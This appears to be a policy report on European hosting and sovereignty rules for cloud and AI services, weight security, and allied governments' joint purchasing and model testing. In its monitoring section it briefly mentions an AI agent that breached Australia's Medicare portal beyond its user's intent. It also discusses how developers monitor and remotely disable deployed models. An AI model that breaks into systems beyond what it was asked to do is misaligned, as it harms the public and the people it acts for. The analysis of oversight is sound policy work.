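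## What European hosting and sovereignty rules do for safety

European governments have put far more effort into setting hosting requirements for cloud services than into writing safety terms for AI models. Hosting requirements are rules on where a service runs, who operates it and which country's law can apply to it. Officials usually call the goal "sovereignty", but they use that word for four different demands, and an AI service can meet some of them but not others.

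Location is the easiest demand to meet. It requires the supplier to store and process the customer's data in Europe. The staffing demand is that only people based in Europe, or only EU citizens, run the service. Legal independence means no foreign government can order the supplier to hand over data or stop serving a customer, and it depends largely on who owns the supplier. Continuity means the service would keep working if a foreign company withdrew its technology.

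Hosting data in Europe does little to make it legally independent of the United States. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company keeps it. In June 2025 Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. European hosting doesn't ensure continued access either, since the US export order of June 2026 covered foreign users wherever the servers were.

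### The dispute over cloud certificates

The EU first tried to settle these questions with a cybersecurity certificate. EUISS (2025), the EU's security think tank, traces the European Cloud Certification Scheme (EUCS) to a draft that ENISA released in December 2020. Some governments wanted the scheme to include a sovereignty requirement because of American laws that help the US government access data. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* describes three levels of certificate (basic, substantial and high). It also describes earlier drafts that would have required some cloud companies to have a head office in the EU and store European data there.

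In *Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2023), AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, called the headquarters and ownership rules discriminatory and accused officials of mixing legal questions into a technical document. Supporters replied in a statement carried in Global Security Mag's *EUCS ensuring full transparency and protection for European cloud users* that Europe needed the rules to protect its most sensitive data and to stop its market from fragmenting.

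Hoffmann and Eckhardt's *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* identifies the central dispute as whether sovereignty requirements belong in a cybersecurity certificate. The objection to including them has some force, because a data centre operator can be excellent at keeping hackers out and still have to obey a foreign court. But a hospital can lose control of its patient records either way, so it needs to know about both risks, whether or not one certificate covers them.

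National experts were due to approve the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services in June 2024, but officials withdrew it from the agenda days before the meeting, and two years later the EU still had no certificate. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission still hadn't explained how far each country could add its own criteria. The last draft dates from March 2024 and apparently leaves out "High+", the level that would have covered sovereignty. Eurosmart complains about this omission in *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations*.

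France already had its own scheme, SecNumCloud, under which its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, qualifies cloud services after checking their security. Since 2022, suppliers have also had to be legally independent, with their head office in the EU and shareholders from outside the EU holding no more than 24% each or 39% together. French policy is to put the state's most sensitive data on qualified services.

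But SecNumCloud doesn't exclude American technology. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified a service from S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in France and is controlled by the French defence group Thales. This arrangement does well on location, staffing and legal independence, but S3NS still needs Google for new versions of the software.

Most of Europe hasn't followed France. Cullen International's *Only a few national cloud schemes include sovereignty and data residency requirements* (2026) surveyed 19 EU countries in April 2026. The few schemes with sovereignty rules use different tests, such as caps on foreign shareholdings or a head office in the EU, so a supplier that qualifies in one country may have to qualify again in the next.

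### How the Commission scores a bid

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, published in October 2025, set out the Commission's own method for buying cloud services for the EU's institutions. It isn't a law and applied only to a single tender, which the Commission had completed by June 2026, but other public bodies can copy it.

Assessors judge each bid on eight objectives. For each one they award a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), from SEAL-0, where companies outside the EU have exclusive control under foreign law, to SEAL-4, where the EU has complete control. They also give points for the bidder's answers and combine them as follows:

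Sovereignty score = sum over the eight objectives of (points won ÷ maximum points) × weight

The weights below are the Commission's. The marks are invented, for a European operator that runs American technology under licence.

| Objective | Weight | Share of points won | Adds to score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: ownership, investment, decision-making | 15% | 80% | 12 | SEAL-3 |
| Legal: exposure to non-EU law | 10% | 70% | 7 | SEAL-2 |
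| Data and AI | 10% | 60% | 6 | SEAL-2 |
| Operations: ability to run without foreign help | 15% | 60% | 9 | SEAL-2 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 40% | 8 | SEAL-2 |
| Technology: openness and common standards | 15% | 40% | 6 | SEAL-2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9 | SEAL-3 |
| Environment | 5% | 80% | 4 | SEAL-3 |
| **Whole bid** | **100%** | | **61** | **SEAL-2** |

The bid's overall level is the lowest level in the column, here SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* gives SEAL-2 as the minimum for this tender, so the bid stays in the competition and its 61 points count towards its quality mark. If the assessors had given it SEAL-1 for its supply chain, they would have rejected it, even if every rival had a lower score.

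Oddly, an AI model's origin can limit a bid's overall SEAL level but would hardly affect its score. According to the guidance, a service needs AI designed in the EU to reach SEAL-3 on data and AI. A bid that relied on an American frontier model would therefore stay at SEAL-2 overall if the assessors treated the model as a critical part of the service. In the score, EU control over how companies develop and host AI is one of four factors in an objective worth 10%, so it would account for about 2.5 points if the four counted equally.

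The Commission acknowledged other weaknesses in the method. It relied on companies' own declarations, which took staff a lot of work to check, and SEAL-4 proved unrealistic because Europe depends on foreign chips. None of the eight objectives concerns what an AI model might do, so a bidder could replace a carefully tested model with an untested one from the same country and keep all 61 points.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

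The European Commission proposed much stronger rules on 3 June 2026. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require every public body in the EU to buy cloud services that meet at least the lowest of four "Union assurance levels". National governments would decide which activities matter to public order, such as policing, defence or running a power grid, and require level 2, 3 or 4 for them.

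The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the requirements. At level 1, the supplier needs a base in the EU and must keep its equipment and its customers' data there, unless the customer asks otherwise. It can assess its own compliance. From level 2, an independent auditor, whom the supplier chooses and pays, must check the service every year. An American-owned company can still qualify at level 2 if it shows that it has prevented foreign access to data and foreign interference with the service. Level 3 requires staff who are EU citizens and normally excludes companies under foreign control. At level 4, no foreign company may control the software's development.

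It's unclear how an American-owned company could satisfy an honest auditor at level 2. The Commission writes in the proposal's introduction that the European versions of their services that cloud companies now sell "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign law still applies to them. An auditor might accept a legally separate subsidiary with its own staff and encryption keys, but its parent company would still have to obey American orders.

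The Commission could open level 3 to companies from particular foreign countries. A country would qualify only if it had no way to force a company to disrupt its service or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. After the export order of June 2026, the US would struggle to meet either condition. British-owned cloud companies would also need the Commission to open level 3 to the UK.

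The Act is still a proposal. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Most of it would apply a year after it entered into force, and public bodies could then take up to 12 months to change supplier. So if the Parliament and Council passed it at the end of 2027, some ministries wouldn't have to move until the end of 2029.

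A public body that wants a frontier model could ignore the levels if no approved service offered an adequate alternative, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. Buyers could plausibly claim either exception for the best American models. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. Its complaints include the public-order test used to decide who needs more than level 1.

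The Commission also wants to replace the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law behind the EUCS. Its January proposal, *Proposal for a Regulation on the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity* (2026), covers ENISA's role, certification and the security of technology supply chains. There is no public sign that it had become law by early December. The two proposals could resolve the old dispute, because certificates would cover technical security and the assurance levels would cover foreign control. The Commission says work on the EUCS will now resume.

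### Are the rules protectionist?

Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, makes the trade objection on behalf of CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, that a cloud company could have excellent security and still lose business because of where its owners are. Public bodies would then have fewer suppliers and would probably pay more for worse services.

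The Commission's own documents partly support the critics. One stated aim of the Act is to raise European companies' share of the cloud market by 2035, after it fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Public bodies buying innovative cloud or AI services would also have to give credit for European technology, with a suggested limit of 15 points out of 120. The October framework rewards jobs and investment in the EU, which don't make a ministry any safer from a foreign order.

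According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members of the European Parliament want the Act both to give Europe more control over essential technology and to help its own industry grow.

The ownership rules are easier to defend. Three companies from outside the EU hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign customers of an AI model within hours. World trade rules on public purchasing allow exceptions to protect public order, which is probably why the Commission used the phrase "public order" in its test. Its legal case looks reasonable for a police database but weak for a museum's website. The US may ignore that distinction, since it suspended its technology deal with Britain partly over a tax that had nothing to do with AI.

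### Four ways to run a model

The demands an AI service meets depend mostly on who holds the model's weights and who runs the servers. The last column of the table gives the highest assurance level each arrangement could plausibly reach if the Act passed as proposed.

| Arrangement | Location | Staffing | Legal independence | Continuity | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model reached by API | Only if the developer offers it | No | No | No | 1 |
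| The same model in an American company's European cloud | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | 1, or 2 if an auditor accepts the safeguards |
| The same model run by a European operator under licence | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For a while, without updates | 3 |
| Open-weight or European model on local servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from chips | Yes | 4 for a European model |

A developer that supplies its model through an API can meet the demand on location, as OpenAI does by offering data storage in Europe and Britain, but it can't meet the other three demands while it runs the service itself.

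A ministry that uses an American company's European cloud usually gets a firmer promise about location, and sometimes European support staff. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can all offer this. But the service then depends on two American companies, the cloud company and the developer, and a US government order to either could stop it.

A **European operator** makes a bigger difference. The US government can't give orders directly to a French or German company, and if the weights are already on the operator's servers, the model will keep working if the developer stops cooperating. SAP's planned service for German officials is a version of this arrangement, although it depends on Microsoft as well as OpenAI. After a cut-off, the operator would lose updates and security fixes, and the US could threaten its supply of chips if it kept using the model against US wishes. The Commission's guidance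 describes much the same position at SEAL-2, where a service survives a break with its foreign supplier but gets no more patches.

To reach level 3, the operator and any subcontractor that helped provide the service would have to be free of foreign control. The American developer could therefore supply the software but not help run it. Auditors would also have to see the source code of the parts that affect security, which an American developer might well refuse to show. The operator would also need a plan for moving to another product if a foreign government imposed restrictions.

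A ministry can meet all four demands by running a **model on local servers**. It could use one of Mistral's models, or download an open-weight model from an American or Chinese company. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy. The main disadvantage is quality, because open-weight models were months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. Level 4 might also exclude the foreign models, because a foreign company controls their development. That depends on whether a model's weights count as software. EU law defines software as computer code, and it's unclear from the Commission's annexes whether weights qualify. The levels wouldn't apply if the ministry ran the model on its own machines, because it wouldn't be buying a cloud service.

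The Act would also tell governments to encourage open-source software. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this principle a structural challenge for companies that sell proprietary software. The challenge looks mild for frontier developers, because officials could still consider cost, security and performance.

### What the rules protect

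Hosting rules are useful security terms. A hospital that moves its AI service to a European operator makes it much harder for a foreign government to read patients' records or shut the service down. The Act would also require suppliers to list their software components and accept audits from level 2 upwards. Customers could claim compensation if a supplier broke the rules.

None of the four assurance levels includes a test of a model's behaviour. A model that gave accurate instructions for making a biological weapon could run on level 4 servers maintained by EU citizens with security clearance. The Commission would answer that the AI Act covers dangerous models and the new law covers foreign control. That division is sensible as long as governments don't assume that a "sovereign" model is safe.

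The rules also barely address theft of the model. They protect the data that customers put into a service or generate by using it, but not the model's weights, which belong to the developer. General cybersecurity standards would give the weights some protection, but the October framework set a low minimum. Its SEAL-2 level calls for security at EAL2, the second lowest of seven grades in an international system for evaluating products. That may be enough for ordinary office software, but a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to steal a frontier model.

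### More copies of the weights

Putting a closed model on a European operator's servers creates another copy of its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, and nobody could get the weights back once a thief had copied them.

Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. With one site, the yearly risk is 1%. With 20 sites it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.05%.

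An extra European site matters less than this suggests if the developer already uses many data centres. Adding one equally secure site to the 20 raises the yearly risk of losing the weights from 18% to 19%. If the new site's own risk were 5%, the total would be 22%. Developers therefore have good reason to refuse small or inexperienced operators. The added risk would be greatest if each of the EU's 27 countries wanted its own copy, and much smaller if they shared two or three well-guarded sites.

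A ministry that hosts a local copy of a model gets the benefits, but theft of that copy could harm people anywhere. A government acting only in its own interest will therefore want more copies than is good for the world. Open-weight models don't raise this problem because anyone can already download them.

Encryption can reduce the risk. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, so the operator's staff can run a model without being able to copy it. Since 2025, Google has sold Gemini models with this kind of protection for use in customers' own buildings. The protection isn't perfect, particularly against an attacker who has the machine and plenty of time.

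### Monitoring and emergency fixes

Developers monitor how people use their models, partly to catch criminals and partly to detect when an AI agent has done something its user didn't intend. If the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal had run on a sealed government server, OpenAI would have had no records to search, and the operator might not have known what to look for.

The proposed rules would make this monitoring harder. From level 2 upwards, data that customers generate by using a service couldn't leave the EU, and no foreign company could use it to train an AI system. Auditors should also look for contracts that let the supplier use the data only to deliver the service. These limits are good for privacy, but they would stop staff in San Francisco from reading suspicious conversations or using them to improve the model's filters. An American developer could employ a monitoring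 team in Europe at level 2, but at level 3 a company free of foreign control would probably have to do that work.

Suppliers would also have to block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the service. The aim is to stop a foreign company from switching off a ministry's software. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may need to disable a model quickly. It can do so for every customer at once if the model runs on its own servers, but with local copies it would have to contact each operator and rely on them to install the fix.

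A government can deal with much of this in its contract with the operator. It could require the operator to run the developer's filters, log what agents do, install urgent fixes by a set deadline, and report serious incidents to the developer and the AI Office with personal details removed. These duties would cost little compared with the hosting, but the Act wouldn't require them.

### Could local control allow better inspection?

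Local control could also improve safety, because an agency with a model on its own servers can study it more closely. The agency could examine the model's internal calculations as it answers, or retrain a copy to find out what it can do without safeguards. It could spend months on this without the developer seeing its methods. It could also be sure that government ministries were using the version it had tested, whereas a developer can change a model behind an API overnight.

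Agencies can already do all of this with open-weight models. With a closed model, what they can do depends on the licence. Encryption makes a developer willing to supply a local copy, but it also prevents the operator from examining the weights. A government that wanted both a local copy and inspection would have to negotiate a separate right for a few named experts to examine the model.

The EU has less need of local copies for this purpose, because the AI Act lets the Commission ask for a model's weights wherever the developer keeps them. Britain has no such power, so a local copy with a right to inspect it would be worth more to AISI, though it would be a lot to ask of a developer.

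Governments can choose different arrangements for different uses. An American company's European cloud is probably good enough for drafting letters. A ministry could keep a tested open-weight model on local servers for emergency services, in case it loses its usual supplier. For models as capable of hacking as Mythos, it would be safer to keep the weights at a few heavily protected sites and send inspectors there, although the US government could still tell the developer not to let them in.

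## Joint purchasing and joint testing by allied governments

European countries could share a few well-guarded copies of a frontier model instead of each asking for its own. They could also purchase jointly, which means that several governments or public bodies buy through one negotiation or contract. Britain, Canada and Australia could do the same.

To win better terms through joint purchasing, governments need a single negotiator, so that the developer can't play them off against each other. They have to commit their spending in advance, or the negotiator will have little to offer, but they also have to be willing to buy from another supplier. They need a common set of terms too, because if one country wants incident reports and another wants a discount, the developer will grant whichever it would rather give.

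### What ten buyers could do that one can't

If ten governments each spent the illustrative £100 million a year with Anthropic, together they would account for about 1.9% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 0.19% for one government. At OpenAI, the ten governments' share would be a little over 3%. Either company would notice losing that much revenue. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $15.6 billion in a year, and at that average rate it would replace the ten governments' spending in about eight days.

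Under the bargaining formula, pooling purchases helps governments only if it changes more than the scale of the deal. If ten identical governments pool their purchases and nothing else changes, the value of the deal and both sides' outside options all grow tenfold, so each government gets what it would have got alone. The table uses the earlier example, in which the deal is worth £100 million and the government keeps 40% of the surplus. All figures are in millions of pounds per government.

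| | Government's outside option | Developer's outside option | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Ten governments, nothing else changes | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Ten, and the developer struggles to replace them | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Ten, after preparing a good substitute together | 40 | 30 | 52 |
| Ten, with no acceptable rival | 0 | 30 | 28 |

A developer can easily resell the computing power that one lost customer would have used, but it might have to cut its prices to resell ten customers' worth at once. Governments that buy together may therefore have more leverage, but they gain more by sharing the cost of getting a rival's model ready to use. If they have no acceptable rival to switch to, each does worse than a government that negotiates alone but has one.

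Whether a rival is acceptable depends on how far the leading models are ahead of cheaper ones, including those anyone can download. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls this lead the "frontier premium". The premium is small for drafting letters, so a group of ministries could credibly threaten to switch suppliers. It may be very large for finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Governments can still make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for their business, but this doesn't protect them if the United States cuts off access.

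Pooling also suits safety terms because many of them cost the developer the same however many customers benefit. Suppose an independent security audit costs £20 million and each government values it at £5 million. No government would pay for it alone, but ten together would value it at £50 million.

The same reasoning applies to the month's delay that would cost Anthropic about $280 million and spare Britain $150 million of expected harm. Two countries of Britain's size would together gain $300 million, and ten would gain $1.5 billion. The ten could compensate Anthropic by paying about $28 million each, but a country that paid nothing would be just as well protected, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

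### Legal routes

Public bodies in different EU countries can already award a contract together. They can also use another country's central purchasing body, an organisation that buys on behalf of others. The purchasing body typically signs a framework contract, under which each public body places its own orders. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission can also buy jointly with national authorities.

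The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would give the European Commission a much larger role in joint purchasing. Once it had an agreement with at least two member states, the Commission could buy AI systems, software and cloud services for public bodies across the EU. It could sign framework contracts on behalf of these bodies, or buy services and resell them. A steering committee with a representative from each participating country would approve the direction of each purchase, but the Commission would choose the procedure and award the contracts.

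The law firm Eubelius notes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that a city council could join even if its national government hadn't. The firm calls the Commission's role "rather unique" in EU procurement law and wonders whether one framework could suit so many different projects. The steering committee could also admit public bodies from EFTA countries, such as Norway and Switzerland, and from countries applying to join the EU, but Britain is in neither group.

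Under the proposal, public bodies would choose which purchases to take part in. The Commission might therefore have to negotiate without knowing how much they would buy, which would weaken its bargaining position. The steering committee could strengthen that position by setting minimum purchases as a condition of joining. The articles on joint buying don't require the Commission to ask for any safety terms.

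Britain, Canada and Australia don't have a common procurement law, but they could agree on a clause and each put it in their own tenders without a treaty or a joint contract. A developer that refused the clause in a British tender would know that it faced the same clause in Canadian and Australian ones.

### The proposals and their safety terms

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, an article by three guest contributors, connects buying with testing more clearly than any other proposal. It proposes that Britain and Canada share procurement, standards and verification, with AISI and its Canadian counterparts evaluating whether companies meet the standards. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The article doesn't specify what a developer would have to promise, but a product that failed the shared tests could lose sales in both countries.

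Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a bigger scheme, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would each commit a fixed share of their purchasing in areas such as telecommunications and robotics, and let the others' suppliers compete. Brookings points out that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, although very little of that is AI. The scheme would favour secure and reliable systems that customers can move between suppliers. But its main aim is to build up the members' own industries, so it would do more to reduce their dependence on American developers than to get safety terms from them.

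In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends agreements between governments and developers that would guarantee a country's access to frontier models and set conditions for contracts with that country's private companies. He wants governments to negotiate jointly and to protect themselves against rising prices, reduced supply when computing power is scarce, and a complete cut-off. These terms concern access, and he doesn't ask for testing rights or limits on releases.

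Governments could get more control by building a model together. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, argues that members of such a partnership would influence how it trained and controlled its models, which no customer can do, but says that a partnership wouldn't favour safety "by default". That seems right, because governments that had spent billions on catching up would be under great pressure to release a model.

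### Lessons from vaccines and medicines

The EU's largest experiment in joint purchasing was for COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2020 its governments agreed to let the Commission negotiate for them and promised not to hold separate talks with the same manufacturers. Officials from the Commission and seven countries negotiated the contracts. By November 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, or about €15 a dose.

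The EU got good prices at first. A price list that a Belgian minister briefly published in December 2020 put the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at €12 a dose, about a quarter less than the US was paying. But the price reportedly rose to €19.50 under a May 2021 contract for up to 1.8 billion more doses. The EU was as large a buyer as before, but other manufacturers had run into trouble, so it had worse alternatives and badly wanted this vaccine.

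Supply was a bigger problem, even for a buyer representing 450 million people. AstraZeneca delivered only about a third of the 300 million doses the EU had expected by June 2021. The contract required only a vague "best reasonable efforts", and the Commission had to sue before the two sides settled. The auditors found that the Commission had limited leverage over supply problems after signing, though its later contracts had stronger terms on delivery. Governments also agreed to bear some of the manufacturers' liability for side effects.

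Denmark, Norway and Iceland have pooled their purchases on a much smaller scale. In 2019 their hospital purchasing agencies launched a joint tender for a few older medicines that were prone to shortages. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, so some suppliers don't think it worth serving, but the three countries together have about 12 million. The agencies cared more about reliable supply than price, and how much they saved is unclear from public figures. In a later tender for antibiotics, they gave credit for environmental standards in production. This is a useful precedent for AI, since a buyer could similarly reward a developer for how it tests a model.

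A sole supplier is harder to bargain with. Belgium and the Netherlands negotiated together for Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug with no close substitute, but the talks failed in 2017 and the Dutch made their own deal later that year. But in 2018 the two countries reached a joint deal for Spinraza, which treats a muscle-wasting disease and also had no rival at the time.

Vaccine buyers had two advantages that AI buyers lack. Governments were almost the only customers, whereas frontier developers sell mostly to companies and individuals. Manufacturers also couldn't sell a vaccine in the EU until regulators had approved it, so the negotiators could concentrate on price and delivery. Nobody has to approve a frontier model before its launch, so governments that buy one together would have to negotiate over safety as well. They would also need rules for new versions because, unlike a delivered vaccine,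 a model can change every few months when its developer replaces it.

### Agreements between testing institutes

Governments have made more progress on sharing tests. After AISI evaluated Mythos Preview in April 2026, Kendall told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

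Australia signed a memorandum with Britain the following month. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on new capabilities and risks, and to do joint research on how to test for them. Australia was still setting up its own institute, so most of the information would presumably come from Britain at first.

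Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods. The two governments will send sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". The announcement covers much of what the RUSI paper proposed on testing and standards, but not its proposal for shared procurement.

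Neither announcement gives one country's institute access to a model that a developer has supplied to the other's.

Both countries also belong to an international network of ten members, including the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, when the network replaced "safety" in its name with measurement and science (UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025)). In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable (the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

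The members have also run three joint tests, mainly to improve the institutes' methods. One examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Another covered AI agents and issues such as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Government, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The first test, in November 2024, used a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission to compare results.

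The US helped lead that first exercise but isn't among the participants listed for the next two. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). Other members advocate for their own interests too, but unlike the US, they don't have authority over the companies whose models everyone wants to test.

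### Can shared results replace access?

If a British test shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, Australia learns about as much as it would from running its own test. Sharing the result saves money, spares the developer from supporting ten teams of testers, and means fewer people have access to versions without safeguards. Shared results are less useful for local questions, such as whether the safeguards work in Japanese or whether an agent could break into a particular country's benefits system.

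Published evaluations may also omit the most useful details. A paper by the Canadian institute, summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, favours being open about methods but withholding sensitive material on cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and ways round a model's safeguards. That is sensible for publication, but a partner institute trying to protect its own hospitals would need some of this material, so governments have to share it privately.

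Relying on one institute for early warnings also means that every government loses them if the institute loses access to new models. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI in September 2026, any country that depended on AISI would have lost its warnings too.

Unpublished access agreements determine what AISI can pass on. AISI says it shares findings with its counterparts abroad, so the agreements evidently allow some sharing. The clearest public evidence is of sharing with the US. When the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said it planned to work closely with AISI on feedback to the companies. The two institutes then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together. There doesn't seem to be a similar public statement about passing results to Canada or Australia.

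Article 78 of the EU AI Act offers another route by letting the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement to protect it. AISI isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify.

Britain could ask for its access agreements with developers to name the partner institutes. AISI could then send those institutes its safety findings within, say, a week, and the developer could object only to the release of specific trade secrets. This would place little burden on the company, which might prefer it to requests for separate tests from every ally.

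### What breaks a pool

The simplest threat to joint bargaining is that one country makes a side deal. Germany reportedly arranged to buy 30 million extra vaccine doses from BioNTech in September 2020, three months after promising not to negotiate separately. An AI developer could make a more tempting offer. If joint bargaining would bring each country a safety term worth £5 million, and a developer offered one of them a data centre worth £50 million to drop out, that country would probably accept. It would still benefit from the safety term if the others won it, whereas a country that leaves a group negotiating over price loses the discount.

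The US government could make such offers too. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that the US might see an independent group of buyers as a security problem and use bilateral deals to break it up. It also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, before suppliers find ways to do without that country. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the bargain itself, arguing that offering American companies permits, subsidies and tax breaks in return for access would only deepen Europe's dependence.

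National champions cause a different problem. France would like its partners to buy from Mistral, and Canada would like them to buy from Cohere, but neither country gains much from promoting the other's company. Leicht complains that governments support their national champions by forcing their own staff to use inferior products. He sees a better role for Mistral as a fallback that European allies could support together in case the US cut them off. This would improve all their outside options, provided the others were willing to pay for a French company.

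A jointly owned developer might cause less rivalry, and European countries have agreed to set one up. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the European Future AI Lab will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost of competing at the frontier at about $500 billion over four years, over 400 times as much. The lab could produce useful research, but for now it doesn't give Europe a credible alternative supplier.

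Allies also differ in what Washington lets them see. Five Eyes channels would suit classified test results, but they exclude Japan, South Korea and every EU country. Winter-Levy notes that Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries shortly before the June export order. A government with early access has good reason not to risk losing it to help one without. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes allies' frustration over this at the Ankara summit in July, but says they argued about it only informally.

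Joint decisions are also slow. The EU signed its contract for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine four months after Britain and the US made their deals. By the end of January 2021, roughly one person in seven in Britain and one in forty in the EU had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine, although British regulators had also approved vaccines sooner. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. If a group spent a year negotiating terms for one version, that version would be obsolete by the time they agreed, so the contract would have to cover later versions automatically.

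The US could also retaliate. Brookings says Washington might attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage governments from joining. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments. The draft said that members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, couldn't join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target seems to have been a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a buyers' group of US allies. It isn't known whether the department sent the letter.

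Allies don't always give in to such pressure. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that Europeans were resisting American plans for the alliance. They would find it harder to agree on a plan of their own.

A narrower arrangement would give Washington less to object to and leave the members fewer terms to agree on. Britain, Canada and Australia could each write contracts that require AI developers to report serious incidents promptly and to let the three countries' institutes share test results on the models the governments buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australian MPs that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, so the three governments could start with that clause in their next contracts.
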